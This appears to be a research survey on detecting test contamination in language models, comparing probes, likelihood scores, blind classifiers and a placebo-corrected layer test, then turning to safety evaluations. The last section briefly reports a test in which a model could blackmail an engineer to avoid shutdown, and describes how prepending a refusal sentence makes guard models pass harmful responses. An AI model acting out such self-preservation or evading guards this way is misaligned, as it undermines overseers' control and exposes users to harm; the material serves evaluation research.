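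An evaluator could still use local dimension for the narrower question of whether an open model was fine-tuned on a particular kind of text. If the model's local dimension fell sharply on school arithmetic after fine-tuning but hardly changed on other text, its developer probably trained it on similar material. The evaluator needs copies of the model from before and after fine-tuning to make this comparison.

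### DICE: a classifier on one layer

Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DICE*, built a detector for what they call *in-distribution contamination*, which is training on close imitations of a test. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions. In some runs, 10% of the data consisted of questions from one half of the GSM8K test, or of reworded versions of those questions. The table gives the resulting accuracy:

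| Fine-tuning data | Half used for training | Other half | Average of five other mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions only | 4.4% | 5.6% | 27.2% |
| With original questions | 94.1% | 15.7% | 26.1% |
| With reworded questions | 29.7% | 30.4% | 24.7% |

The reworded questions raised accuracy equally on both halves but lowered it slightly on the other tests. This pattern resembles the shallow generalization that Spiesberger and colleagues found on MuSR.

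To build their detector, Tu and colleagues first measured the distance between the last-token vectors of the contaminated and uncontaminated models at each layer, for each question. They chose the layer where this distance was most often largest, which was between layers 29 and 31, near the top of the model. They then trained a small neural network on the vectors from that layer, mainly to tell whether a vector for a GSM8K question came from the contaminated or the uncontaminated model.

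The classifier's AUC was between 99.4% and 100% on every version of GSM8K tested, including the half it hadn't trained on and a version with larger numbers. It did equally well on a second model, which was contaminated with the reworded questions. On the original questions, Min-K% had an AUC of 91.7% for the first contaminated model but only 34.3% for the second.

These results are less impressive than they look, because the classifier distinguishes between models rather than between items. Every vector labelled "uncontaminated" in the AUC tests came from the same fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning changes a model's vectors in many ways, so the classifier could have learned to recognize that model without learning anything general about contamination. A harder test would use many clean and contaminated models from different developers.

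Tu and colleagues used DICE to score Llama 2 7B and ten models fine-tuned from it, five of them by other organizations. On both GSM8K-like tests and other mathematics tests, the average DICE score rose with accuracy and accounted for 61% to 75% of the variation in accuracy. They present this correlation as a way to predict performance, but it is a warning sign for a contamination detector, because a model that improved through legitimate mathematics training might also score high.

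DICE uses a geometric distance to choose the layer, but it detects contamination with a trained classifier. It doesn't measure whether the vectors of contaminated questions are more compact or have a lower dimension.

### Answer probabilities layer by layer

A model may settle on an answer in an earlier layer when it remembers the answer than when it has to calculate it. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on mathematics problems in *MemLens*, and renamed the method LogitTrace in a later version of the paper. They used the *logit lens*, which applies a model's final output step to the vector from an earlier layer. This gives next-token probabilities for each layer, as if the model had stopped there.

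At the position where the answer begins, He and colleagues keep only the probabilities of the ten digits and rescale them to add up to 1. For each layer, they record these ten probabilities, their entropy and their maximum, plus the change in each from the previous layer, for a total of 24 numbers. A small neural network then classifies the whole sequence of layers as contaminated or clean.

The researchers had expected the model to settle on the right digit early for contaminated problems, but several digits often stayed likely across many layers, even for clean problems. On average, one digit became dominant earlier for contaminated problems, though it was not always the correct one. The classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 68.7% with the first third of Qwen2.5-7B's layers and 95.2% with all of them.

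The table shows how many problems the classifier flagged in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with a check based on perplexity:

| Version of the problems | Contaminated, classifier | Clean, classifier | Contaminated, perplexity | Clean, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.6% | 5.6% | 87.6% | 1.1% |
| Reworded | 63.1% | 2.2% | 29.2% | 0.4% |
| Slightly altered | 60.1% | 1.5% | 19.0% | 0.0% |
| French translation | 20.0% | 1.5% | 10.8% | 0.7% |

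The classifier's advantage is largest on reworded and slightly altered problems, but it missed 80% of the translated ones.

The labels are the main difficulty, because He and colleagues had no record of what the models had trained on. For the Qwen models, they counted a problem as contaminated if it came from the AIME competitions of 1983 to 2024 or from MATH-500 and the model's completion exactly matched the official answer. The clean problems came from other sets, which they describe as newer than the models. The two groups therefore differ in source and probably in difficulty, and every problem in the contaminated group is one the model got right. A classifier could do well by detecting confident, correct answers, whether the model remembered them or worked them out.

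An experiment with known exposure gives better evidence. He and colleagues took problems that the classifier had almost always marked as clean and fine-tuned the model on them for 32 passes using LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a smaller set of added ones. The share flagged by the unchanged classifier rose from 2.2% to 45.1% in the largest version. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 17.8% to 78.5%.

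So exposure changes the signal, but the model now answered at least a third of the problems correctly without the classifier flagging them. The experiment also can't separate memory from correctness, because the training increased both. A useful control would be a model that learned to solve the same problems by training on different ones.

The same doubt applies when He and colleagues use the classifier on the mathematics questions in MMLU. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it flagged 94.9% of them as similar to seen problems, and the model's accuracy was 33 percentage points higher on the flagged questions. Memorization could explain this, but so could easy questions that the model solves with confidence.

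This detector uses the hidden vectors only to determine which digits they would lead the model to write, so, like DICE, it isn't geometric in the strict sense.

### A probe trained on randomly chosen texts

In *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) avoid labels that depend on date or correctness. They start with texts the model can't have seen, either because they are newer than the model or because ChatGPT wrote them for the purpose. They then fine-tune a copy of the model on a randomly chosen half. Because the split is random, neither topic nor style can reliably separate the texts the copy has seen from those it hasn't.

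They then place each text in a prompt that asks whether the statement is correct, and take the copy's last-token vector at one layer. They train a linear probe on these vectors to distinguish seen texts from unseen ones. Finally, they run the texts they want to investigate through the original model and apply the probe to its vectors.

The probe reached an AUC of 69.8% on WikiMIA and 60.3% on ArxivMIA, a test that Liu and colleagues built from scientific abstracts. They report that it beat all the likelihood-based methods they compared it with, but these AUCs are far too low for judging a single test item.

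The weakness may come partly from training the probe on one model and applying it to another. The probe learns how two passes of recent fine-tuning change a copy's vectors, then has to detect the effect of a text that appeared once or a few times among billions of others in the original model's training data. The probe's training sets were also small, with 100 texts for WikiMIA and 200 for ArxivMIA.

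Even these modest results may be too favourable. Both tests use newer texts as the unseen group, so a detector could separate the groups by date rather than by whether the model had seen the texts. Liu and colleagues also used a fifth of the labelled examples in each test to choose the layer and learning rate, and an evaluator would not have such labels for a model whose training data is secret.

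### Drift after a gradient step

The kernel divergence score measures how far the vectors of the test items move when a model is fine-tuned on those items. *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the weights by one small step that makes the answer less likely, separately for each question and answer, and compares the model before and after.

The detector records the loss, the raw score of the correct token, and the position of the final-layer vector along a fixed random direction, both before and after the step. It also records the distance the vector moved. A simple classifier combines these seven numbers. Only the distance is a purely geometric measure, and the loss and token score are ordinary output measures.

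Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, each on 500 questions from each of three sets. Their classifier separated seen items from unseen ones with an AUC of 90% to almost 100%, compared with 82% to 90% for Min-K%. But many of the unseen items were questions with plausible wrong answers, and others concerned events after the model's training. For example, "What is the capital of France?" could appear with "Paris" in a seen item and with "Lyon" in an unseen one. A model trained on neither item would still assign "Paris" a higher probability. The classifier may therefore be separating true answers from false ones rather than seen items from unseen ones.

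The gradient step also seems to matter less than the method's name suggests. On WikiMIA questions in Llama 3.2 1B, the AUC was 96.0% with all seven numbers and 95.0% without the four taken after the step. It is also unclear whether the step moves seen items more or less than unseen ones. After rescaling, seen items moved less along the random direction (0.332 against 0.505) but slightly farther overall (0.722 against 0.703).

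### Recall and inference in reasoning traces

Outsiders can rarely access the vectors inside commercial models, but some of these models display the reasoning they write before answering. In *When Reasoning Leaks Membership*, Hu, Shang and colleagues (2026) use this reasoning to test whether a model has seen a passage. They give the model the passage, encourage it to recall whether it has seen the text before, and ask it to predict the next word. A separate, small language model then converts the reasoning into a vector.

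To interpret that vector, they build an axis between two kinds of reasoning. One end is the average vector of the reasoning about 50 famous proverbs, such as "An apple a day keeps the doctor...", which most models can complete from memory. The other end is the average for 50 vague openings such as "As is often said...", which have no obvious continuation. The score is

1 − (distance along the axis from the recall end) / (length of the axis).

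If the axis is 10 units long and a passage's reasoning lies 3 units from the recall end, the score is 0.7.

The reasoning often repeats words from the passage, so Hu and colleagues first remove the part of the reasoning's vector that points in the same direction as the passage's vector. Without this correction, the AUC for Gemini 2.5 Flash on scientific papers fell from 72.1% to 60.8%.

Across four reasoning models, the average AUC for a single passage was 69.4% on scientific papers and 74.8% on books. Combining the passages from each document raised these figures to 89.4% and 93.5%. Results for single passages from papers were weakest for GPT-5-mini, at 58.5%, perhaps because it shows only a summary of its reasoning. Detection using only Claude Sonnet 4's final answers on the papers was close to guessing.

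The unseen papers and books all appeared after May 2025, so they are newer than the seen ones, and the older books are probably also better known. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 placed a sentence about the Mock Turtle in the right part of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. A model could learn to do that from summaries and quotations without training on the book itself.

The axis lies in the representation space of the small model that reads the reasoning, so the method is an output-based check with a geometric score. It can show that the evaluated model writes as if it recognized a passage, but it doesn't measure how that model represents the passage internally.

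### A direction between reasoning and recall

All these detectors test for exposure to particular texts or to a kind of text. Other researchers study whether a model's vectors show how it is answering. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing for rote answers, in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

They collected questions that call for reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, and questions that call for recall, such as the capital of the United States. At each layer, they calculated

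*r* = average vector of reasoning questions − average vector of recall questions,

using the last token of each question, just before the model begins its answer. A question's position along *r* then indicates which group it resembles more.

Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate how much reasoning each question in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, requires. The rank correlation between these ratings and a question's position along *r* was 0.840 in Llama 3 8B and 0.752 in Mistral 7B. The same direction separated the two groups across several subjects and in both English and Chinese, so it probably reflects more than vocabulary. Programming problems from MBPP and HumanEval lay near the boundary, which the researchers attribute to the problems requiring both recall and reasoning.

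They also added multiples of *r* to the vectors while the models were answering. Pushing towards reasoning improved performance on reasoning questions, and pushing the other way improved it on recall questions. This is evidence that the direction affects how models answer, rather than only correlating with the type of question. However, they tuned the strength of the push on separate examples and chose its sign by question type, so the method requires knowing in advance whether each question calls for reasoning or recall.

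Hong and colleagues labelled all of GSM8K as reasoning without checking whether a model had memorized any of it, which limits what their work can show about contamination. A model like ERNIE, which could write out most of GSM8K, might recite an answer to a question labelled as reasoning. The direction could therefore reflect what a question appears to require rather than what the model does.

Researchers could test whether the direction detects memorized answers by fine-tuning a copy of a model on the answers to half of a new set of mathematics problems. If the trained half then moved towards the recall end of the direction while the equally difficult untrained half stayed in place, the direction would be responding to memory. If neither half moved but accuracy rose only on the trained half, the direction would be responding to the type of question.

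Such an experiment would also have to check whether further training changes the direction itself. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one direction can separate reasoning from recall, but points out that studying a model at one moment can't show whether that direction later changes. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* found that supervised fine-tuning can substantially move the directions linked to other behaviours. If it also moves this one, a question's position could change even though the model still answers it in the same way.

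## Tests on item sets that differ only in exposure

Many detectors that use a model's internal states scored highest on collections in which the unseen texts are newer than the seen ones. Researchers build collections this way because a company may disclose its training data's cutoff date even if it keeps the data private, and anything written after that date must be unseen. But newer texts also differ in topic, vocabulary and format, so a detector can separate the two groups by these differences without detecting exposure.

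### Separating the groups without the model

A *blind classifier* uses only the text of the items and never queries the model under test. If it can separate seen from unseen items, a detector's success on the same items is weak evidence that the detector measures exposure. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built blind classifiers for eight published test collections. On every collection, the blind classifier did better than the best reported detector with access to a model.

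WikiMIA, one of these collections, takes its seen texts from Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and its unseen texts from pages from 2023 onwards. Das and colleagues first tried a simple rule that labeled a text as seen if it mentioned no date from 2023 or later. The rule correctly identified 52.3% of the seen texts and mislabeled 5% of the unseen ones. At the same error rate on unseen texts, the best published detector identified 43.2% of the seen texts, and a classifier based only on which words each text contained identified 94.7%.

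Braun repeated the check with a different set of text features and reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.855. Balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracy on seen texts and its accuracy on unseen texts, so guessing gives 0.5. The evidence for the kernel divergence score, the probe trained on randomly chosen texts and the gradient-drift detector comes partly from WikiMIA or questions made from it.

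Matching the two groups more carefully can still leave differences that reveal which items were seen. One collection compares scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a term from the files of a conference with a deadline on March 8. Another collection contains only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but Project Gutenberg added the unseen ones to its site later, after changing the links in its page headers from `.htm` to `.html`. Using small differences like these, a blind classifier identified 55.1% of the seen books with 1% false alarms, compared with 18.8% for the best detector. It still identified 16.6% when Das and colleagues gave it only the text of the books.

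Das and colleagues describe the existing detectors as performing "worse than chance" on these collections. This is a little unfair, because most of their blind classifiers learned from labelled examples of both groups, whereas a score such as Min-K% uses no labels. When a detector loses to such a classifier, nobody can tell how much of its score comes from dates and how much from exposure, but the loss doesn't prove that the detector responds only to dates.

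### How to build exchangeable sets

Two sets of items are *exchangeable* if nobody could tell them apart from their text alone, so that only exposure in training can separate them. Braun makes this a condition for running a contamination test at all and describes three ways to meet it:

- *Random injection.* Researchers split a pool of items at random, train a model on one part and withhold the other. Any difference between the parts is then due to chance, but the researchers must control the training. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, trained and released models of this kind.
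- *A commissioned twin.* Writers produce new items to match the old ones, as they did with GSM1k for GSM8K. The match is only approximate, but a blind classifier can test it. Braun proposes this check for GSM8K and GSM1k but hasn't yet run it.
- *A held-out part of the same corpus.* The Pile's developers set aside some of its documents for validation and testing. These resemble the training documents, although some sources in the Pile may drift over time.

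Das and colleagues recommend the Pile and the newer DataComp-LM for the same reason. DataComp-LM's developers trained models on random samples of a much larger web collection. They trained most of those models only on documents that had passed a quality filter, so researchers have to apply the same filter to the unseen documents.

Most benchmarks have no second, exchangeable set of items, so this kind of test can't be used on them. Braun suggests that benchmark authors withhold a random subset of the items when they release the rest. This would take little effort and give later evaluators an exact reference set, as long as the withheld items stayed private.

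### Near-chance results on the Pile

Likelihood-based detectors lose most of their apparent success when the seen and unseen texts no longer differ in date. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five such detectors on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. The seen texts came from the Pile's training split and the unseen texts from its test split. On six of the seven sources, including Wikipedia and scientific papers, no detector reached an AUC of 60%. On the seventh, GitHub code, AUCs were as high as 71.7%.

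They then kept the model and the kind of seen text the same, but replaced the unseen Wikipedia texts with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The table gives the AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter model:

| Detector | Unseen texts from the Pile's test split | Unseen texts from newer articles |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 51.6% | 68.0% |
| Loss compared with a reference model | 57.9% | 79.6% |
| Min-K% | 51.7% | 71.9% |
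| zlib ratio | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Loss compared with altered copies of the text | 52.0% | 62.6% |

A paper that reported only the right-hand column would seem to have a useful detector.

Duan and colleagues trace much of this to overlap. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word runs in an unseen Wikipedia text from the Pile also occur in its training data, compared with 13.9% for the newer articles. When they kept only the unseen texts with an overlap of 20% or less, the AUC of Min-K% on medical papers rose from 51.2% to 79.2%. An evaluator who removes every reference item that resembles the training data, in order to make the reference set cleaner, also makes it different from the suspect set.

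The weak results have at least two causes. First, models train on most texts about once, which leaves little trace. Duan and colleagues found that detection improved steadily in models that had made more passes over the same data. Second, the boundary between seen and unseen text is unclear. When they replaced 5% of the tokens in seen texts with tokens of similar meaning, the detectors classified nearly all the altered texts as unseen, even though a lightly reworded test item matters almost as much for contamination as an exact copy.

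Better membership inference attacks help somewhat. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, scaled up the reference-model attack LiRA to models with up to a billion parameters. The attack succeeded, but its AUC stayed below 70% in practical settings. So the models carry some trace of individual texts, but it is too faint to show whether most of them were in the training data. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that these attacks work on language models only when the evaluator pools many documents. That favours judging a whole benchmark over judging each question.

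### Models with known exposure

The Pile results concern ordinary documents, but Oren and colleagues ran an experiment closer to benchmark contamination. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text with test sets inserted between 1 and 100 times. The test items made up about 20 million of the 20.2 billion training tokens.

Liu and colleagues ran their activation probe and six likelihood-based methods on this contaminated model. They compared 1,000 questions that it had seen with 1,000 that it had not, for each of two benchmarks:

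| Method | PubMedQA, 1 exposure (AUC) | CommonsenseQA, 2 exposures (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| Loss compared with altered copies | 53.0% | 50.0% |
| Min-K% | 47.5% | 49.6% |
| zlib ratio | 46.1% | 48.8% |
| Lower-case comparison | 50.7% | 49.2% |
| Comparison with a smaller model | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Activation probe | 54.0% | 51.9% |

The same probe had reached 69.8% on WikiMIA. It still came first here, but only by a point or two. With a fifth of the questions set aside for tuning, about 800 remained in each group. An AUC for groups of that size typically varies by about 1.4 points by chance, so the 54.0% may reflect a real difference between the groups, while the 51.9% could easily be chance. Neither score would be useful for deciding whether the model had seen a particular question.

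The order test, which compares a file's published order with random shuffles, also failed to detect test sets that the model had seen only once. The p-values for three such sets ranged from 0.156 to 0.478. In further experiments, Oren and colleagues found that the test became reliable at about four exposures, and at ten or more every p-value was below one in ten billion.

*Hubble* (2025) suggests that exposures too few to detect can still affect scores. Its models include some trained with test items inserted a known number of times and otherwise similar ones trained without them. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on items from PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. Membership inference was harder when there were fewer copies. Accuracy on other items from the same benchmarks mostly didn't improve, so the models had memorized particular items rather than learned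 the task. For some items inserted in multiple-choice form, more copies lowered accuracy when the researchers asked for the answer in a different format.

### Reading the vectors before the answer

Braun accepts probes as a reasonable instrument but argues that researchers have been misusing them. One problem is where in the text they read the vectors. Suppose a contaminated model answers 90% of the seen questions correctly and 60% of the unseen ones. If a probe reads the vector after the correct answer, that vector can reflect how well the answer fits the model's expectations. The probe could then separate the two sets by picking out the questions the model can answer, which would only measure the accuracy gap again rather than explain it. It would give the same result if the seen questions were simply easier.

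Liu and colleagues' probe is open to this objection because its prompt contains the whole item. Braun's rule is to read only the question and any answer options, and to take the vector at the last token of that text.

This removes the most direct way competence can affect the result, but probably not every way. In the late layers, the vector at the last token of a question already largely determines the probabilities of the answer's first token. That vector may therefore differ depending on whether the model is about to answer confidently or is unsure, whether its confidence comes from memory or skill. Braun recommends also averaging the vectors over the whole question as a check, which should weaken this effect but not eliminate it.

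### Comparing the profile across layers

The next problem is what to compare the probe with. An obvious method is to train a control classifier on features that don't depend on the model's computation, such as character sequences, length and punctuation, and to subtract its accuracy from the probe's:

excess at layer ℓ = probe accuracy at layer ℓ − control accuracy.

Braun tested this on artificial data in which the model had memorized nothing, so a test at the usual 5% level should report contamination in about 5% of runs. Using the largest excess across the layers, the test gave false positives in 3% of runs with 96 control features, 53% with 400, and 99% with 1,200. A classifier fits more noise when it has more features but no more training examples. The control classifier's accuracy therefore fell from 65.2% to 57.0% as the control set grew, which made the probe's advantage look larger.

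Braun's alternative tests how accuracy changes from layer to layer and ignores the overall level. It takes a weighted sum of the layers' accuracies, with weights that add up to zero. Suppose the probe's accuracy is 55%, 58% and 62% at three layers with weights of −1, 0 and +1. The result is 7 points. Subtracting a control accuracy of 50% from every layer leaves 5, 8 and 12, which still gives 7 points, so the size of the control set no longer matters. In the simulations, the false positive rate stayed at or below 2.5% for all three sizes.

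The change also fits the question better because differences in wording are present in the starting vectors, before the model has computed anything, while recognition of a whole question has to appear in later layers. The drawback is that a signal of equal strength at every layer would also cancel out.

### The placebo baseline and the permutation test

A profile that rises with depth still doesn't prove memorization, because later layers may represent differences in wording more clearly. When Braun simulated this, up to 72% of tests on clean data gave a false positive. In another simulation, the surface differences faded with depth, and the test could no longer detect real memorization.

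The remedy is to measure the profile that surface differences produce on their own. Braun takes reference items that the model has not seen and splits them into two groups by a surface property, such as length. The model has seen neither group, so memorization can't explain any profile that a probe finds between them. This is the *placebo baseline*. Braun searches for a split that is about as easy to separate at the starting vectors as the suspect and reference sets are. The final statistic is

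*T* = Σ *w*_ℓ × (probe accuracy at layer ℓ − placebo accuracy at layer ℓ),

where *w*_ℓ is the weight of layer ℓ. In the simulation that had given 72% false positives, this correction reduced the rate to 5%. The method needs twice as many reference items as suspect items, with half for the comparison and half for the placebo. Using a smaller placebo raised the false positive rate from 6.7% to 21.7% in one of the two simulators.

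To test whether *T* is larger than expected by chance, Braun shuffles the "seen" and "unseen" labels many times, retraining the probe and recalculating its part of the statistic each time. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the real one. Retraining accounts for the role of chance in which pattern the probe learns. A method that resampled the items but kept the trained probe fixed had a false positive rate of up to 8.7%, compared with 2% to 2.5% for the shuffles. In simulation, the procedure detected memorization 80% of the time when memorization added about one to two points to the probe's accuracy.

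### What the audits found

Braun first applied the procedure to two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters. On WikiMIA the raw results were positive, but a blind classifier could separate the sets, and in that case the procedure gives no verdict. On GitHub and Wikipedia texts from the Pile, the blind classifier did no better than guessing, with balanced accuracies from 0.490 to 0.521. All four audits on the Pile texts found no sign of memorization, with p-values from 0.94 to 1.00.

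Braun takes this as evidence that the procedure works well on clean comparisons. But when there is no effect, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and four values this close to 1 are unusual. The audits reuse the same texts across models, so the four results aren't independent. Still, *T* was negative in all four, and the correction had lowered it further each time. The procedure may be subtracting too much, which would avoid false alarms but miss real contamination.

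The stronger test used Oren and colleagues' contaminated models. They had inserted a random part of the test file of PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, and Braun recovered the withheld part by comparing the inserted items with the full public file. The blind classifier scored between 0.508 and 0.515, as it should after a random split. Braun compared 7 exposures with 50, and had the probe read either the question alone, about 7 words, or the full record of about 44 words:

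| Exposures | Text read | *T* | p with a fixed baseline | p with baseline variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | +0.0035 | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | +0.0049 | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | +0.0108 | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | −0.0046 | 0.909 | 0.803 |

One result looks significant only with the placebo correction (p = 0.0075). It comes from the model with fewer exposures, and reading less of the same items reversed its sign.

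The correction was the cause. The placebo baseline depends on a random split of the reference items, but the shuffling procedure had treated it as exact. Braun repeated the split eight times for each audit and found that the baseline varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled results did. The variances of independent sources add, so with a ratio of 1.3 the total spread is √(1 + 1.3²), or about 1.64 times what the test had assumed, and a result has to be 1.64 times as large to be equally surprising. Including the baseline's variation raised the p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and none of the four audits found contamination.

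The PIQA result for 50 exposures is the most informative because the order test's p-value was so small that the software returned zero. The model had clearly retained something about the file, yet the probe did not detect it. However, the order test depends on how well each question predicts the next one, while the probe is applied to one item at a time. The model may therefore have learned the sequence of the file without representing the individual questions as familiar in any way that the probe could detect. Running Min-K% on the same inserted and withheld questions would help to show whether the weakness lies in the probe or in the signal.

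### How far the null results reach

These results don't rule out an internal sign of familiarity in language models. The probe is linear, so it would miss any difference that doesn't lie along a single direction in the vectors. The models tested have at most 1.4 billion parameters, and larger models memorize more. Only one benchmark had known, random exposure. The placebo split also depends on a surface property that the evaluator chooses, and in simulation a poor choice cut the detection rate from 82.5% to 45%.

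The procedure also has not been calibrated against known numbers of exposures. Braun plans to insert random halves of a benchmark into the training data of small models between 0 and 32 times, and to find the smallest number of exposures that the probe can detect. Until then, nobody can conclude from a null result that, for example, the model saw these questions fewer than ten times.

Calibration would matter most for cases like GSM8K, where some models score lower on the matched new questions. If a probe known to detect even a few exposures to a question found none, the score gap would probably reflect adaptation to the style of the test instead of memorized questions. The same result from an uncalibrated probe wouldn't support that conclusion. Even a calibrated probe would help little against a dishonest developer, who could hide the signal while keeping the higher score.

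### Dimension, kernels and layer trajectories

No detector based on intrinsic dimension, kernels or layer trajectories has clearly passed a test on exchangeable sets. Most have never faced one.

The most direct evidence is on intrinsic dimension, and it is negative. In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, local dimension failed to separate seen from unseen Pile texts. *Less is More* found that dimension fell after fine-tuning, but these drops didn't separate individual items either.

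Choi and colleagues' kernel divergence score has come closest to passing this test, because it tracked the share of training texts in samples from six parts of the Pile. But when an evaluator mixes two samples in changing proportions, even a chance difference between them can produce a correlation near 1 or −1. The sign of the correlation is therefore better evidence than its size. It was positive for all six parts, which had a 1 in 64 probability of happening by chance.

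Choi and colleagues could make this result much stronger by running the score on two random halves of the validation split, where any correlation must be due to chance, and by repeating the test on a model known to have trained on the Pile. The training data of their main model, Mistral 7B, are private, so its "seen" and "unseen" labels are assumptions.

The competence problem that Braun describes also affects He and colleagues' layer trajectories, which use the probabilities of the answer's digits, and Ranjan and colleagues' gradient-drift detector, which uses the loss on the answer. A blind classifier with some general knowledge could also spot the wrong answers in many of Ranjan and colleagues' unseen items.

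These detectors would probably lose most of their accuracy on exchangeable sets, though this is an inference rather than a finding. The failure of one linear probe doesn't prove that kernel or trajectory methods would fail too, particularly those that fine-tune the model and measure how it changes. But likelihood scores and the activation probe both looked useful on collections split by date and fell close to chance on collections that weren't, so the burden of proof is on proponents of the newer methods. Researchers could easily test any of these methods by fine-tuning a small model on a random half of a new benchmark, checking the two halves with a blind classifier, and seeing whether the detector can tell them apart.

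The table compares the main methods, including those that use only a model's outputs. The last two columns list the most likely errors, based on the evidence so far.

| Method | Access needed | Verdict on | Reference data | Cost | Typical false positive | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap search | Training data | Item | None | Search of the whole corpus | Shared source text or stock phrases | Rewordings and translations |
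| Likelihood scores | Token probabilities | Item | Known seen and unseen texts to set a threshold | One run per item; far more for LiRA | Older or predictable text | Items seen once or twice |
| Completion prompts | Written output | Item | None | A few answers per item | Text that the model can infer | Stored items that the model doesn't write out |
| Order test | Token probabilities | Whole file | Shuffled copies of the file | 65 files in under a day for a 7-billion-parameter model | Files in a meaningful order | Paraphrases, scattered items, one exposure |
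| PaCoST | Answers and the probability of "Yes" | Whole benchmark | Paraphrases | Two answers and two confidence checks per item | Unclear paraphrases | Training on many paraphrases |
| Fresh matched test | Written output | Whole benchmark | New items of equal difficulty | Writing and checking the items | New items that are harder | Rote matching of the format |
| Liu and colleagues' probe | Weights | Item | Texts that are certainly unseen | Fine-tuning a copy of the model | Differences in date or topic | Items seen once or twice |
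| Braun's profile test | Internal vectors | Whole set | Exchangeable unseen items, twice as many as suspect ones | One run per item, then minutes of statistics | An unlucky placebo split | Signals that are weak, nonlinear or equal at all layers |
| Kernel divergence score | Weights | Whole benchmark | Sets of equal size and similar content | One pass of fine-tuning | Small benchmarks | Leaks in large benchmarks |
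| Local dimension | Model before and after fine-tuning | Kind of text | Unrelated text for comparison | Two runs per text and a neighbour search | Legitimate training on similar text | Individual leaked items |
| Layer trajectories | Internal vectors | Item | Labelled seen and unseen problems | One run per item and a small classifier | Problems that the model solves with confidence | Translated items |
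| Gradient drift | Weights and gradients | Item | Labelled seen and unseen items | One training step per item | True answers compared with false ones | Unknown for items seen only in pretraining |

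## Safety evaluations: learned behaviour or recognised test patterns

A typical safety test consists of a few hundred harmful requests, and the score is the share that the model refuses. The right response is nearly always a refusal, so memorizing the answers would help a model very little. But a model may have learned to refuse requests that look like well-known test prompts, and may still comply with similar requests in another form.

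Developers often deliberately train models on public collections of harmful prompts to teach them to refuse such requests. Evidence that a model has seen a safety prompt therefore does not imply misconduct, and the score may still be accurate. The important question is whether the behaviour carries over to requests that look different.

### Training on imitations of a test

One of Anthropic's tests places a model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. Misaligned behaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the training responses also included ethical reasoning. But training on close imitations of the test didn't reduce misalignment on separate automated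 audits.

A very different set of conversations, in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice, worked better. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the model's test results as much as training on about 85 million tokens of imitation dilemmas, and the model also did better on a broader alignment assessment. Two models with the same low failure rate on a test can therefore behave differently elsewhere.

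Broad training doesn't always generalize either. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs performed about the same on realistic chat and agent tests as models trained on documents about badly behaved AIs.

### Familiar prompts and new ones

The obvious check is to test models on newly written prompts, as GSM1k did for arithmetic. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) did this for guard models, which screen requests or responses for harmful content. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of 1,300 published prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. That 57-point gap is far larger than any on GSM1k. But the new prompts were probably harder, because they hid the harm in their context while the published ones were openly harmful. The gap therefore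 doesn't prove that the guard had trained on the published prompts.

*SSP-Bench* (2026) compares models' scores on fixed public tests with their scores on freshly generated prompts. The average of the fixed refusal tests had a correlation of 0.73 with scores on the fresh prompts, but correlations for individual tests ranged from 0.68 for WildGuard to −0.06 for LlamaGuard-1. Models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.84). A new safety test therefore needs harmless prompts too, or a model could pass it by refusing everything.

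### Refusal phrases as a shortcut

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang et al., 2026) traces one narrow pattern in guard models to the training data. WildGuardMix, a public training set, has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Half of these responses are refusals, and every refusal is labelled "unharmful". A guard trained on this data could learn to treat the words of a refusal as proof that a response is safe, even when harmful content follows.

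To test this, they added a stock refusal sentence to the start of harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. WildGuard-7B, which was trained on this dataset, changed its verdict from harmful to unharmful for 37.7% of the 282 responses. It had labelled only 67.4% of them as harmful without the added sentence, so the addition reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. Neutral sentences, such as one about the capital of France, changed the verdict for only 0.7%.

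Two guards trained on Aegis2, which has more varied examples of safe responses, barely showed the effect. Refusal sentences changed their verdicts for 5.6% and 4.9% of responses, compared with 5.3% and 3.6% for neutral sentences. This fits the training-data explanation, but the guards also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove it.

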